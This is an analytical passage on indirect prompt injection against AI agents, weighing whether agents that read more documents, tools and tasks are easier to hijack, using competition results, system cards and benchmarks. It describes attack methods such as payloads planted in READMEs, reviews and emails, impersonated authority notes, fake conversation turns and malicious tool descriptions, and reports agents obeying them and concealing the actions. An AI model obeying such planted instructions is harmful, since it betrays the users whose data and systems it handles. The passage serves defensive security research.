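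| Attack queries per behaviour | Share of behaviours broken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
| 10 | close to 100% for most models |
| 100 | nearly all, for most models |

This is about as fast as the simple formula predicts. If each try has a 20 percent chance of success, at least one of ten independent tries will succeed 89 percent of the time. At 40 percent per try, that rises to over 99 percent. No large group of hard-to-break behaviours slowed the climb, but selection is much of the reason. Participants had already broken every behaviour on every model in the competition, and the organisers replayed attacks known to have worked at least once. The curve therefore describes an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, rather than one who is guessing.

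Attacks often transferred between models, which makes such a library easier to build. Those that beat the more resistant models tended to beat weaker ones too. One template, with only the harmful task changed, worked for 58 percent of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 45 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one model and use it on another. For the same reason, a payload that hijacks one user's agent will probably hijack many others.

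The later competition dealt only with indirect injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 used agents that call tools, 15 used coding agents and 8 used agents that operate a screen. In one, the user asks for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains the attacker's instructions. The attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

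An attack counted as a success if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also concealed it. Code checked the action, and a judge model checked that the final reply didn't reveal it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers placed the payload in the last piece of text before the model's turn, so it was always in the agent's context, and these rates measure how often an attack succeeds once the agent has read it.

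The reported hijack rates are probably too high for ordinary conditions. Participants saw the whole preceding conversation, knew exactly which tool call they needed to produce, and could revise a payload after watching it fail. An attacker who posts a hotel review and waits has none of these advantages. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. On the other hand, a hijack counts as a failed attack under the concealment rule if the agent mentions it, and the organisers switched off extended reasoning on most of the models.

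Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. This doesn't prove that p is constant or that enough tries will break anything, because Dziemian and colleagues counted every distinct successful attack, including repeated successes in the same scenario. If only a tenth of scenarios were vulnerable and people kept attacking those, the total would still rise in a straight line, but the share of scenarios broken at least once would level off.

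The two competitions also can't be used to measure progress. Success rates fell from 27.1 percent to 8.5 percent or less, but the later competition divided successes by attempts instead of sessions and added the concealment rule. Its 8,648 successes were about 3.2 percent of attempts, close to the 3.4 percent from a year earlier. Neither figure describes a typical attacker, since a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the 2026 results.

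Neither competition varied the agent's workload. They show that people who keep trying do get through, which supports the part of the argument about repeated chances. They don't show whether a busy user's agent encounters many payloads.

### What developers report

Developers have started to publish attack success rates over repeated attempts, which are more useful than a single average. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 left out these rates when Anthropic was already publishing them. OpenAI has since included them in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which reports a test by Gray Swan using 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

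An attacker's success rate over the hundreds of readings a busy agent might do depends on how much vulnerability varies between scenarios. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, 8.5 percent after 15 attempts would mean about 0.6 percent per attempt, and a 45 percent chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. If attacks nearly always work in a few scenarios and never in the others, the figure after 100 attempts would still be 8.5 percent. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. The difference matters a lot in practice, because in the second case a developer could find the weak scenarios and fix them.

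In OpenAI's own test, which uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, resistance to a single indirect injection rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. That made failures about 18 times rarer, while in Gray Swan's test the chance of a break within 15 attempts fell only about threefold. The two improvements aren't directly comparable, because the tests use different attacks and count failures differently. But Gray Swan's figures seem a better guide to what a new attacker could do, because its test starts from attacks that people invented. OpenAI also trains its models against automated attackers like GPT-Red, and models tend to improve most against the kinds of attack they were trained on.

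The flagship's score also doesn't apply to every model in use. In October 2026 OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol into the paid versions of ChatGPT and GPT-6 Luna into the free one. Bao Yilong of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn gives their resistance to indirect injection as 97.13 and 95.80 percent. If the test was the same, Sol fails 14 times as often as Astra, and Luna 20 times. At Sol's failure rate of 2.87 percent, 100 independent readings would produce at least one hijack 95 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent at Astra's rate of 0.21 percent. Those totals assume that GPT-Red's attacks resemble what an agent meets in real work, which they surely don't, but they show how much a small difference in failure rate matters to an agent that reads a lot.

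TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate at about 0.05 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat, and higher for attacks through tools and outside content. The 2025 competition also found models weaker against attacks from outside text. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result to date on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, so the leading developers are at least competing to resist these attacks.

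More exposure does no harm if the agent never obeys the instructions planted by attackers. OpenAI in effect tested this by placing a simulated message board where an agent on a browsing task would come across it. The board was full of instructions to do improper things, such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both found the board in at least 97.5 percent of runs, so their exposure was nearly equal. Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 percent is a poor guide to normal use. But the comparison separates reading from obeying more cleanly than most, and it shows why the argument about extra chances weakens as p, the chance of obeying on each reading, approaches zero. Even a p of 1 in 10,000 would add up over enough readings, though a test of ordinary size would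 usually record it as zero.

### How many of the documents are poisoned

So far n has been the number of payloads the agent reads. The number of documents it reads is usually much larger, because most contain no payload. If a share *q* of documents are poisoned, meaning that an attacker has put a payload in them, and the agent reads *k* documents chosen independently, then:

chance of reading at least one payload = 1 − (1 − q)^k

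chance of at least one hijack = 1 − (1 − qp)^k

Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an attacker's payload. An agent that reads 10 pages has about a 1 percent chance of meeting a payload, which rises to about 10 percent for 100 pages and 63 percent for 1,000. If the agent obeys 1 percent of the payloads it reads, the chances of a hijack are about 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent. If only one page in 100,000 contains a payload, those chances are about a hundred times smaller. These invented figures show that the same increase in reading can be serious or trivial, depending on how common payloads are. Software that filters retrieved text before the agent sees it lowers the share of pages with payloads that the agent reads.

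For most jobs, q shouldn't be an average over the whole web, because attackers don't place payloads at random. They have good reason to choose pages that agents are likely to open, such as reviews of popular hotels or documentation for widely used software. Inboxes are even easier to reach, because an attacker can email their target directly. Two agents that read the same number of documents can therefore face very different risks.

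Poisoned documents also come in clusters. If one attacker writes ten reviews of the same hotel, an agent may read all ten if it looks at that hotel and will read none if it doesn't. For a given q, clustering makes an agent less likely to meet any payload, but an agent that meets one will probably meet several. If the ten reviews are copies of one another, the other nine may add little to the attacker's chances.

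For a single poisoned page, the effect of k depends on where the page ranks in the search results. Suppose the agent always reads the top k results. If the page ranks third, the agent reads it whether k is 5 or 50. If it ranks fortieth, the agent doesn't read it until k reaches 40. Increasing k therefore mainly helps attackers who couldn't write a page that matches the user's search closely enough to rank high.

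The same applies to files. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README in under 5 percent of runs, but it might open it every time if the user asked for a review of the entire project. The risk from a payload in that file would then rise about twentyfold, even if the model were no more likely to obey it.

### Can clean documents dilute a poisoned one?

More retrieval also brings in more clean documents, which might make a poisoned one less persuasive. This is most plausible when the attacker wants to plant a false fact. If one page lists a hotel's breakfast as included and nine others list it as an extra, the agent has good reason to distrust the first page. An attacker may then need several poisoned pages to outweigh the clean ones.

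An injected command is different, because clean pages rarely contradict it. Nine clean hotel pages contain nothing about whether the agent should forward the user's passport scan. They could still help indirectly, by making the payload look more out of place or by drawing the agent's attention away from it.

Whether the total risk rises depends on how fast obedience falls as the number of documents grows. When the risk is small, it is roughly k × q × p, where p may now depend on k. If going from 10 documents to 100 halves p, the total risk still rises fivefold. Clean documents cancel the extra exposure only if they cut p to a tenth, and the agent becomes safer only if p falls further. An attacker who has secured a top search result gains nothing from the extra documents, so any fall in p makes the bigger job safer against that payload.

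## The case that busy agents are no easier to hijack

An agent that reads more documents may be no easier to hijack if it also becomes less likely to follow the malicious instructions it finds. An experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that this happens in longer jobs. Once a coding agent had read a payload, the attack succeeded about half as often in jobs with several tasks as in jobs with one.

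### The same payloads in longer jobs

Guo and colleagues took their tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, such as modernising an old COBOL program. They used 12 tasks individually and made longer jobs by putting several tasks into separate folders of one project. They kept the original instructions wherever possible, changing mainly the file paths.

In each run, one file contained a planted payload with one of seven goals, such as writing out a list of every file in the project, adding a function that is open to SQL injection, or deleting the system's account file. The same seven goals appeared at every job length. Scripts checked whether the attack had succeeded.

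| Tasks in the job | Number of jobs | Success rate once read | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 23.8% | 20.7–27.2% |
| 2–3 | 10 | 12.2% | 10.5–14.1% |
| 4–5 | 10 | 10.7% | 9.3–12.1% |

Nearly all the fall comes between one task and two or three. The intervals for the two longer groups overlap, so going from two or three tasks to four or five may make no difference. The intervals are narrower than they should be, because they were calculated as if every run were independent, when the runs come from only 32 jobs. Guo and colleagues don't name the model behind these figures. It was probably GPT-5.4, which they used in another analysis of the same two longer groups.

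When attacks on a busy agent failed, it was probably because the agent didn't obey the payload, rather than because it tried to and couldn't. Failures of the second kind would lower the success rate without making the agent any harder to persuade. But when Guo and colleagues put the same instructions at the end of the user's request, GPT-5.4 achieved four of the seven goals every time, so it was able to carry those out. It mostly didn't when the instructions came from a file. For example, one of the four goals was writing a scholarship function that favours some minority groups over others, which it did in at most 10 percent of runs when the instruction came from a file.

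### Reading order, file length and surface

Most failed payloads fail because the agent carries on with its work without reacting to them. In the tool-use tests, GPT-5.4 ignored two thirds of the failed payloads, and GPT-4o ignored 81 percent and explicitly refused fewer than 1 percent. Refusals were also rare in *INFUSE*, at 1 percent of runs or less for each of its 19 models. If agents resist mostly by carrying on with the job, it is at least plausible that a longer job would help them resist.

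Guo and colleagues also tested whether it matters how much the agent has already read when it reaches the payload. They took one office job in which GPT-5.4 had to consult Slack, GitHub, the wiki Confluence and the issue tracker Jira, and ran it in all 24 possible orders, for 1,440 runs in total. The attack succeeded 6.8 percent of the time when the agent read the poisoned source first, then 3.5, 5.4 and 4.9 percent when it came second, third and fourth. There is no clear trend, but the intervals are wide enough to hide a fairly large one, and four sources are not many. (By contrast, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a steep fall for later payloads on the older GPT-4o-mini, with 20 trials at each position.)

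File length made no significant difference either. With GPT-5.4, payloads in longer files did slightly worse (rank correlation −0.34, p = 0.22), but the comparison covers only 15 files and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Where the payload was placed mattered more. In the coding jobs, GPT-5.4 followed payloads in README and TODO files 2.6 times as often as those in code and data files. In the tool-use tests, payloads with travel-related goals worked on GPT-4o 61 percent of the time from web pages and reviews, but only 19 percent of the time from emails. An assistant that goes from clearing an inbox to comparing Lisbon hotels therefore reads more text and also starts reading the kind in which payloads worked best, at least on GPT-4o.

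Differences between models were larger still. The next table gives success rates once read for eight agents facing the same fixed payload wording.

| Model | Coding | Office work | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
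| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

Switching from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.6 would cut the risk in the coding jobs about a hundredfold, while adding subtasks roughly halved it. We may also learn little about other models from the job-length result. In the table, attacks on GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models almost never worked, so tests with this payload couldn't detect any extra protection from a longer job. Gemini has plenty of room to improve, but Guo and colleagues don't break down its results by job length.

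### Why might more subtasks help?

One hypothesis is that a long list of tasks helps an agent stick to what the user asked for. If the user has named five things to do, an instruction that belongs to none of them may stand out, and the agent always has something legitimate to do next. An agent with one small task has less to compare a stray instruction with.

Anchoring to the user's list of tasks is little help, though, when an attacker can disguise a payload as one more task. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, examined 140 attacks that still got through its defence in simulated work environments. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's task. One user had asked the agent to repair a Python installation, and according to the project's README, some unrelated code was necessary for the tests to pass. The agent made the repair and followed the README too. In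 *INFUSE*, GPT-5 also often mistook payloads for prerequisites of its task. Attacks on it succeeded 26 percent of the time, yet it finished the user's task in 94 percent of attacked runs.

An attacker who knows the user's list of tasks can do better still. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write payloads against GPT-4o, then tried the results on GPT-5.4. One successful payload imitated a new message from the user, gave the attacker's goal as an extra first step, and then repeated the user's own instructions. The trained attacker succeeded in 33 percent of 30 test cases, while three standard templates never worked, even in the same locations. The jobs had six to eight subtasks, so a long list did not guarantee safety and gave the attacker plenty of text to copy. An attacker who plants a payload in a hotel review, though, usually won't know what the user has asked for.

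Dilution is another possible explanation, since an agent with a lot to read may overlook the payload, but it may also overlook the user's own words. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that handle images as well as text failed to refuse harmful requests more often as they made more tool calls, and that repeating the original request restored some refusals. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), however, found that adding unrelated text sometimes made models refuse jailbreaks more often. It suggests this is because the extra text makes the signs of an attack easier to detect, which is nearly the opposite of dilution.

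Both of those studies concern harmful requests from users, so they can't establish what happened to the coding agents. A direct test would add duties while keeping the text about the same length, and separately add text without adding duties. Guo and colleagues did neither, so anchoring and dilution are both still guesses.

### What else changed with the number of tasks

The longer jobs differ from the single tasks in more than breadth, and some of the differences could produce a fall by themselves.

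One of them is the mix of surfaces. Guo and colleagues averaged over every place where they could put the payload. A joined project has one README and one TODO file at the top level, however many tasks it contains, while each task adds about 1.4 code and data files, going by the files the study lists. Averaged over the seven goals, GPT-5.4 obeyed about 22 percent of payloads in the README and TODO files and about 8 percent of those in code and data files. If both rates stayed the same however long the job was, the overall average would still fall from about 16 percent with one task to 13 percent with two or three and 11 percent with four or five, because code and data files would make up more of the total.

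This rough estimate assumes that the single-task projects also had both top-level files and that each file counts equally. If so, the mix could explain all of the small drop between the two longer groups, but only about 3 of the nearly 12 percentage points lost between single tasks and jobs of two or three tasks.

The difference between the three groups may come from the tasks themselves, since the groups aren't matched. In *INFUSE*, average attack success ranged from 5 percent on an image-processing task to 52 percent on a technical-writing task. With only 12 single tasks, a few vulnerable ones could raise that group's average considerably.

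The joined jobs also open with an instruction to look around the project and skim its documentation "to understand the context". Guo and colleagues describe this opening only for joined jobs. This wording, rather than the workload, might make an agent less inclined to follow orders in a README, because the agent reads the file as background instead of opening it to find out how to do its only task.

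A fair comparison requires a fixed payload, but that limits what the result shows. The study's basic template is an instruction to do one thing before the user's task, which suits a request with one task better than a list of five. This particular payload was less effective in longer jobs, but a real attacker might restore its effectiveness by rewriting it for them.

The extra tasks were also precise and self-contained, and the instructions told the agent to work through them "one by one". People who give an agent a broad job often leave much more open. *AutoDojo* sorts requests by how much they leave to outside text. Some specify everything, such as a change to a stated address. Others leave a detail to be looked up, such as the amount on a bill. The loosest let the outside text determine the action, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Defences worked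 less well on requests that left more open. "Clear my inbox" is close to the loosest kind, because what the agent has to do depends on the emails. Joining five exact tasks makes the job broader but leaves no more of it to outside text, so the result may not apply to the broad jobs people give their assistants.

### Weaker payloads, but more of them

Even if the fall is real and longer jobs cause it, a busy agent could still face a higher total risk because it reads more. If each poisoned surface independently has a 10.7 percent chance of hijacking the agent, two give the attacker a 20.3 percent chance of at least one hijack, and three give 28.8 percent. The chance for a single-task job with one poisoned surface is 23.8 percent, so a long job with three is riskier, while a long job with two is slightly safer.

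Another fair comparison is between a user who puts five tasks into one job and a user who starts a separate job for each. The agent may read the same poisoned files either way.

| Poisoned surfaces read | All in one job of 4–5 tasks | One in each of several single-task jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 20.3% | 41.9% |
| 3 | 28.8% | 55.8% |
| 5 | 43.2% | 74.3% |

The long job is riskier than any one of the small jobs once it contains three poisoned surfaces, but it is safer than doing the same work as separate small jobs. Whether breadth looks dangerous therefore depends on whether the user would otherwise have done less work or just divided it up differently. (The table counts only the chance of at least one hijack. A hijack in the combined job could do more damage, since that agent has access to everything.)

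These figures go beyond what Guo and colleagues measured, because each of their runs had only one poisoned surface. They are also calculated as if every reading had the same chance of success, but the chances vary widely. GPT-5.4 followed README payloads 86 percent of the time when they called for a list of files, but never when they called for deleting the account file. The real totals for repeated payloads would therefore probably be lower.

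### Breadth in two other benchmarks

*INFUSE* covers 40 tasks and far more runs, but its evidence on breadth is weaker, because its plot of attack success by task compares tasks that differ in too many other ways. It also looks closely at five tasks with high attack success. All five gave the agent at least two surfaces to read, told it to read some of them, and let it explore before acting, but only two were long. This is weak evidence that exploration matters more than length, because the researchers picked these tasks for their high attack success and had no matched group of safer tasks, which might have had the same features.

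*INFUSE* also compares attack success with run length. Models that took more steps on unattacked tasks were easier to hijack, with a correlation of about 0.50 across models. But within each model, the correlation between run length and attack success was about zero, over 21,532 runs in total. The pattern across models therefore probably reflects differences between the models rather than a danger in long runs. The within-model result fits the view that load makes no difference, but it can't prove it, because a hijack can itself change the length of a run. A successful payload gives the agent extra work, while a misled agent may stop early.

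Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested a kind of jailbreak that resembles a long list of subtasks. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, each split by a language model into three to nine harmless-looking pieces, six on average. The attacker is the user, who gives the agent the pieces one at a time. Six of the seven agents refused 88 to 96 percent of the tasks when they saw them whole, but only 6 to 17 percent when the tasks were in pieces.

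Among the split tasks, attack success showed no common trend across the seven agents as the number of pieces grew. Kothamasu and colleagues caution that the tasks differed for each number of pieces, and that only one task was split into three pieces and only one into nine. A more basic problem is that they cleared the agent's conversation history after every piece, so an agent on the ninth piece had no more in its context than an agent on the first. The number of pieces therefore measures how finely the attacker divided the task, and hardly measures the agent's load.

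The benchmark suggests that a long job could protect a user by accident, because an attack that requires many correct steps has many chances to fail. GPT-5-mini failed 198 of the split attacks through error rather than refusal, and in 57 percent of those cases it made its first mistake in the last third of the sequence. Such errors make an agent less likely to complete an attack, but no less likely to attempt it.

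### More tools

Broad jobs usually require more tools as well as more subtasks, but the evidence on tools suggests that having more of them makes an agent easier to hijack. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which each "server" provides a set of tools or data. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) put one server under an attacker's control and varied how many servers the agent had. Attack success rose from 47.8 percent with one server to 58.4 percent with two, 67.1 percent with three and 78.3 percent with five.

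The rise is steep, but the models were old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B), and each new server gave the attacker another target. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the rise to attacks that spread from one server to another. With five servers, the compromised one affected the operations of others 72 percent of the time. An agent could be equally likely to obey an attacker however many servers it used and still produce these figures, because there was more to attack.

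A small pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) hid tools from an agent built on the open model Qwen3.8-27B. With every tool visible, attacks succeeded in 14.8 percent of 108 runs. When the agent instead searched for tools and wrote short scripts to use them, the rate was 9.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. When a separate model chose about 2.4 tools for each job, no attack succeeded. Rai calls this result "largely structural", because the tools the attacker needed were usually missing. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) also found that filtering tools brought attack success close to zero, and the same explanation probably applies.

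Limiting an agent to fewer tools is a sensible defence when the job allows it, but it can fail if an attacker influences which tools are chosen. Rai added one malicious tool whose description demanded that it always be selected, and the language model choosing the tools picked it in all 39 tasks.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of tools on an agent's obedience to an attacker. To isolate it, a test would have to make the tools the attack needs available in every condition and add only harmless ones. It would also need filler text in the condition with few tools to match the length of the extra tool descriptions. In Rai's tests, the descriptions of 200 tools took up about 47,000 tokens each time the model chose an action.

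### Several tasks at once

The coding agents in the job-length experiment worked through a queue of tasks. An agent helping someone plan a trip is more likely to switch between tasks, for example by starting a flight search, answering a colleague, returning to the hotels and then checking the flights again. A language model still generates one token at a time, so tasks in a single context are simultaneous only in that several are unfinished at once.

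Unfinished tasks could either help or hinder an attacker. They could help by making more actions look normal. An instruction to email somebody is out of place if the agent is only comparing hotels, but not if it is also halfway through the inbox. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* cites earlier findings that attacks work better when they closely match the user's real tasks, and an agent with five open tasks gives an attacker five to match. But having all five in view could equally help the agent notice that an injected instruction belongs to none of them.

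No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of having several tasks open at once. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists parallel tool calls as a security risk because malicious content from one tool can contaminate what the agent later does with another. That is a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't show how much risk the extra open tasks add. To measure this, researchers could give an agent the same five tasks, files and payload in every run, and have it finish each task before starting the next in half the runs and switch between tasks in the other half.

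## Whether longer text alone makes injections work better

The three views predict different results when researchers add harmless text around a fixed payload. The payload should succeed more often if load weakens resistance, equally often if load only gives attackers more chances, and less often if a model under load tends to overlook stray instructions. Researchers have found all three results, in different settings.

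### One payload in a longer paper

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It gives a model four jobs with long documents: reviewing a conference paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change, and summarising an email thread. The attacker wants a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 for the paper, a "qualified" verdict for the candidate, approval of the code, or a link of their choice in the summary. GPT-5 wrote 100 documents for each job, ranging from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The team also tested real documents, such as rejected conference papers and emails released in the Enron investigation.

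The study's strongest handwritten attack impersonates someone with authority over the decision. In a submitted paper, it is written as a note from the conference's organisers, who claim to have already accepted the paper and demand a matching score. Without a defence, the attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on every paper and every résumé.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving the same model the same paper, with the same attack, in three versions: only the abstract, the abstract with two random sections, and the full paper. They also changed the task's wording slightly so that it asked for a judgement of only the parts supplied. The table gives the attack success rate with no defence and with each of six defences.

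| Defence | Abstract | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Warning in the prompt | 93% | 90% | 98% |
| Delimiters around the paper | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Task repeated after the paper | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| SecInfer | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| PromptLocate | 13% | 19% | 45% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 0% | 2% | 78% |

SecInfer uses extra computation on each answer. If a detector flags the document, PromptLocate finds the suspicious passage and cuts it out before the model reads the rest. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to resist injections.

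The first row doesn't show whether length weakens an undefended model. The attack already worked 92 percent of the time on an abstract, so the rate could rise by at most 8 points, and with 100 papers the statistical intervals around 92 and 98 percent overlap. The rates in the last two rows started low enough for a large increase to show, and both rose steeply.

The last column seems to contain a mistake, because its figures are identical to the averages over all four jobs. This doesn't change the conclusion. Liu and colleagues elsewhere give 100 percent against MetaSecAlign and 56 percent against PromptLocate for paper review alone, so the true rises may be steeper than the table suggests. It is harder to explain why the attack's success on emails, with the same model and no defence, is 70 percent in one set of results and 97 percent in another. The direction of these results is more trustworthy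 than the exact numbers.

### Does length weaken the model or its defence?

When PromptLocate fails on a long paper, the model reads a payload that the software should have removed. Length has raised one of the three chances that make up the risk of a hijack, the chance that the model reads the payload, without changing the chance that it obeys it. The detector in this pipeline flagged every poisoned full-length paper, so the failures must have come from finding the passage or cutting it out.

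MetaSecAlign differs because its defence is in the model's own weights. The model reads the payload at every length, but it ignores the payload in an abstract and usually obeys it in a full paper, so longer text does weaken its resistance. Commercial models also get much of their resistance from training, so this row is probably a better guide to them than the row for undefended Llama, which had little resistance to begin with.

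This result comes from one small model, and Liu and colleagues warn that it might not hold for the 70B version. A large developer may also train on long documents. MetaSecAlign kept some of its effect in other tasks, cutting the attack's success rate from 97 to 40 percent on emails and from 94 to 71 percent on code. On real résumés, however, the attack succeeded 42 percent of the time without a defence and every time against MetaSecAlign, which suggests that something besides length can make MetaSecAlign fail.

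SecInfer held attacks to a success rate of 1 percent or less on three older benchmarks with short inputs, including AgentDojo. Here it failed 92 percent of the time on an abstract, which is also short, so the difference must come from the attack or the task rather than length. Liu and colleagues argue that short benchmarks overestimate defences. They may be right, but benchmarks differ in much more than the length of their text. MetaSecAlign's result is stronger evidence that length matters, because the same attack on the same papers failed completely when the text was short.

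The benchmark also includes GPT-5.6, a much newer model. Averaged over the four jobs, the impersonation attack succeeded against it 61 percent of the time. Without an attack, the model produced the attacker's preferred outcome only 8 percent of the time. This is surprising, since Guo and colleagues' fixed payloads worked on GPT-5.6 in less than 1 percent of runs.

One likely reason is that the two attacks work differently. Guo and colleagues' payloads were commands to do an extra task, such as listing a project's files. The impersonation attack gives the model a false reason to reach a particular verdict on a question the user asked. A model that reliably ignores commands in a document might still be misled by a false claim that the organisers have accepted the paper. Either way, the 61 percent result is not evidence about length, because Liu and colleagues did not report results for a shorter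 version on GPT-5.6.

### Where the payload sits

Moving the payload inside a document of fixed length made a large difference in one job and little in the others.

| Job | Near the start | Middle | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

In the jailbreak experiments by Shah and colleagues, a harmful request worked best at the very start of a long prompt, where injected payloads work worst. The two findings could both be explained if models respond most strongly to text near the point where they begin their answer. They would then be more likely to refuse a harmful request near the end of the prompt, and more likely to follow a payload placed there.

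This explanation is tentative because the positions differ in kind as well as in distance. The middle position for emails was inside an attachment, and the end position for résumés was a footnote. A model may treat a line in an attachment differently wherever the attachment appears.

### Detectors on whole and divided documents

Liu and colleagues ran nine injection detectors over whole documents, and none worked well, though length might seem less of a problem for software that only scans for injections than for a model that also has a job to do. Two missed every attack in all four jobs, and another two flagged every clean document. PIShield raised no false alarms but missed from 13 percent of attacks (in code) to 85 percent (in emails). Attention Tracker was a better compromise, missing at most 21 percent of attacks, but it flagged 23 to 43 percent of clean documents.

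They then split each document into segments, ran the detector on each one, and rejected the document if any segment looked malicious. Smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but many more false alarms. Larger segments did the reverse, and no size gave a good balance.

Part of this happens because a longer document gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of clean segments. If its errors are independent, it will reject a clean document of 40 segments 33 percent of the time. So a detector that performs well on single paragraphs can be useless on a report, even if it is just as accurate on each segment.

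### The same questions in short and long versions

LongPIBench's undefended model had almost no resistance, so its results don't show whether length can weaken a model that has some. A paired benchmark called LC-Inj-SQuAD has more room to show an effect. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, started with 900 questions about short passages. They had GPT-5.4-mini find the sentence that contains the answer, then write 1,500 to 2,000 words on the same topic to go before it and another 1,500 to 2,000 to go after it, without revealing the answer. This worked for 694 questions. The long versions average 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens.

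Phan and colleagues used five styles of attack, from a bare instruction to a gradual change of subject that imitates normal conversation. The next table gives the average success rate over the five styles for the short version and the long one.

| Defence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% → 87% | 70% → 76% | 76% → 73% |
| Reminder | 90% → 85% | 43% → 81% | 71% → 71% |
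| Instructional | 86% → 87% | 51% → 80% | 65% → 59% |
| Spotlight | 74% → 62% | 57% → 58% | 61% → 52% |
| Sandwich | 62% → 52% | 29% → 25% | 33% → 28% |
| RAGDefender | 83% → 87% | 52% → 81% | 69% → 66% |
| MELON | 46% → 21% | 14% → 11% | 16% → 12% |
| INDIRECT-PIA | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Without a defence, length hardly mattered. The largest change in success rate was a rise of 5 percentage points, on Llama 3.1 70B. The success rate of a bare instruction to that model rose only from 37 to 38 percent, though it had ample room to go higher. Extra text on the same topic, up to about 5,000 tokens, doesn't seem to make these models much easier to hijack.

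The defences are more varied. Reminder puts a line before the document telling the model not to follow instructions inside it, and Instructional warns the model about malicious content. Spotlight puts delimiters around the document, and Sandwich repeats the user's question after it. RAGDefender compares passages and discards any that look out of place. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's task hidden, and flags an attack if the model behaves the same way. INDIRECT-PIA is a trained detector that finds and removes injected instructions.

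All three steep rises, for Reminder, Instructional and RAGDefender, are on Llama 3.1 70B. Phan and colleagues think the longer text dilutes the warnings. Reminder lost almost all its protection against attacks that fake the start of a new conversation turn, whose success rate rose from 23 to 89 percent. On the other two models, Reminder had little or no effect in the short version, so longer text could not weaken it much.

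As in LongPIBench, longer text helped injections most where a defence had been working. But there were exceptions. Sandwich protected all three models in the short version and did slightly better in the long one, and Instructional also kept working on Qwen3.

The low figures for the last two rows come at a price. With MELON in place, the models answered no more than 23 percent of the long questions correctly on average. INDIRECT-PIA let no payload through, but when the attack imitated conversation, it left the models able to answer only 20 to 26 percent of the long questions. A defence can easily stop an attack if it also stops the user from getting an answer. (The team's own filter, MINE, kept average success below 2 percent at both lengths against these attacks.)

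Longer documents helped an adaptive attacker more. Phan and colleagues wrote payloads to get past their own filter, matched them to each document's topic, and planted two in each document, one near each end. Against Llama 3.1 70B with no defence, the attack success rate rose from 90 percent in short documents to 99 percent in long ones. With the Sandwich defence, it rose from 16 to 40 percent. One explanation is that a payload on the document's topic is harder to spot among 4,000 words than among 200.

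### When harmless text protects the agent

Both of those benchmarks test a model that reads one document and answers. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with working email, files, web pages and bank accounts, using 181 tasks with an injected instruction. In one version, the injected instruction sits among ordinary material the agent needs for the user's task, as when an attacker adds a comment to a real web page. In the other, the instruction appears alone, as when the attacker controls the whole page.

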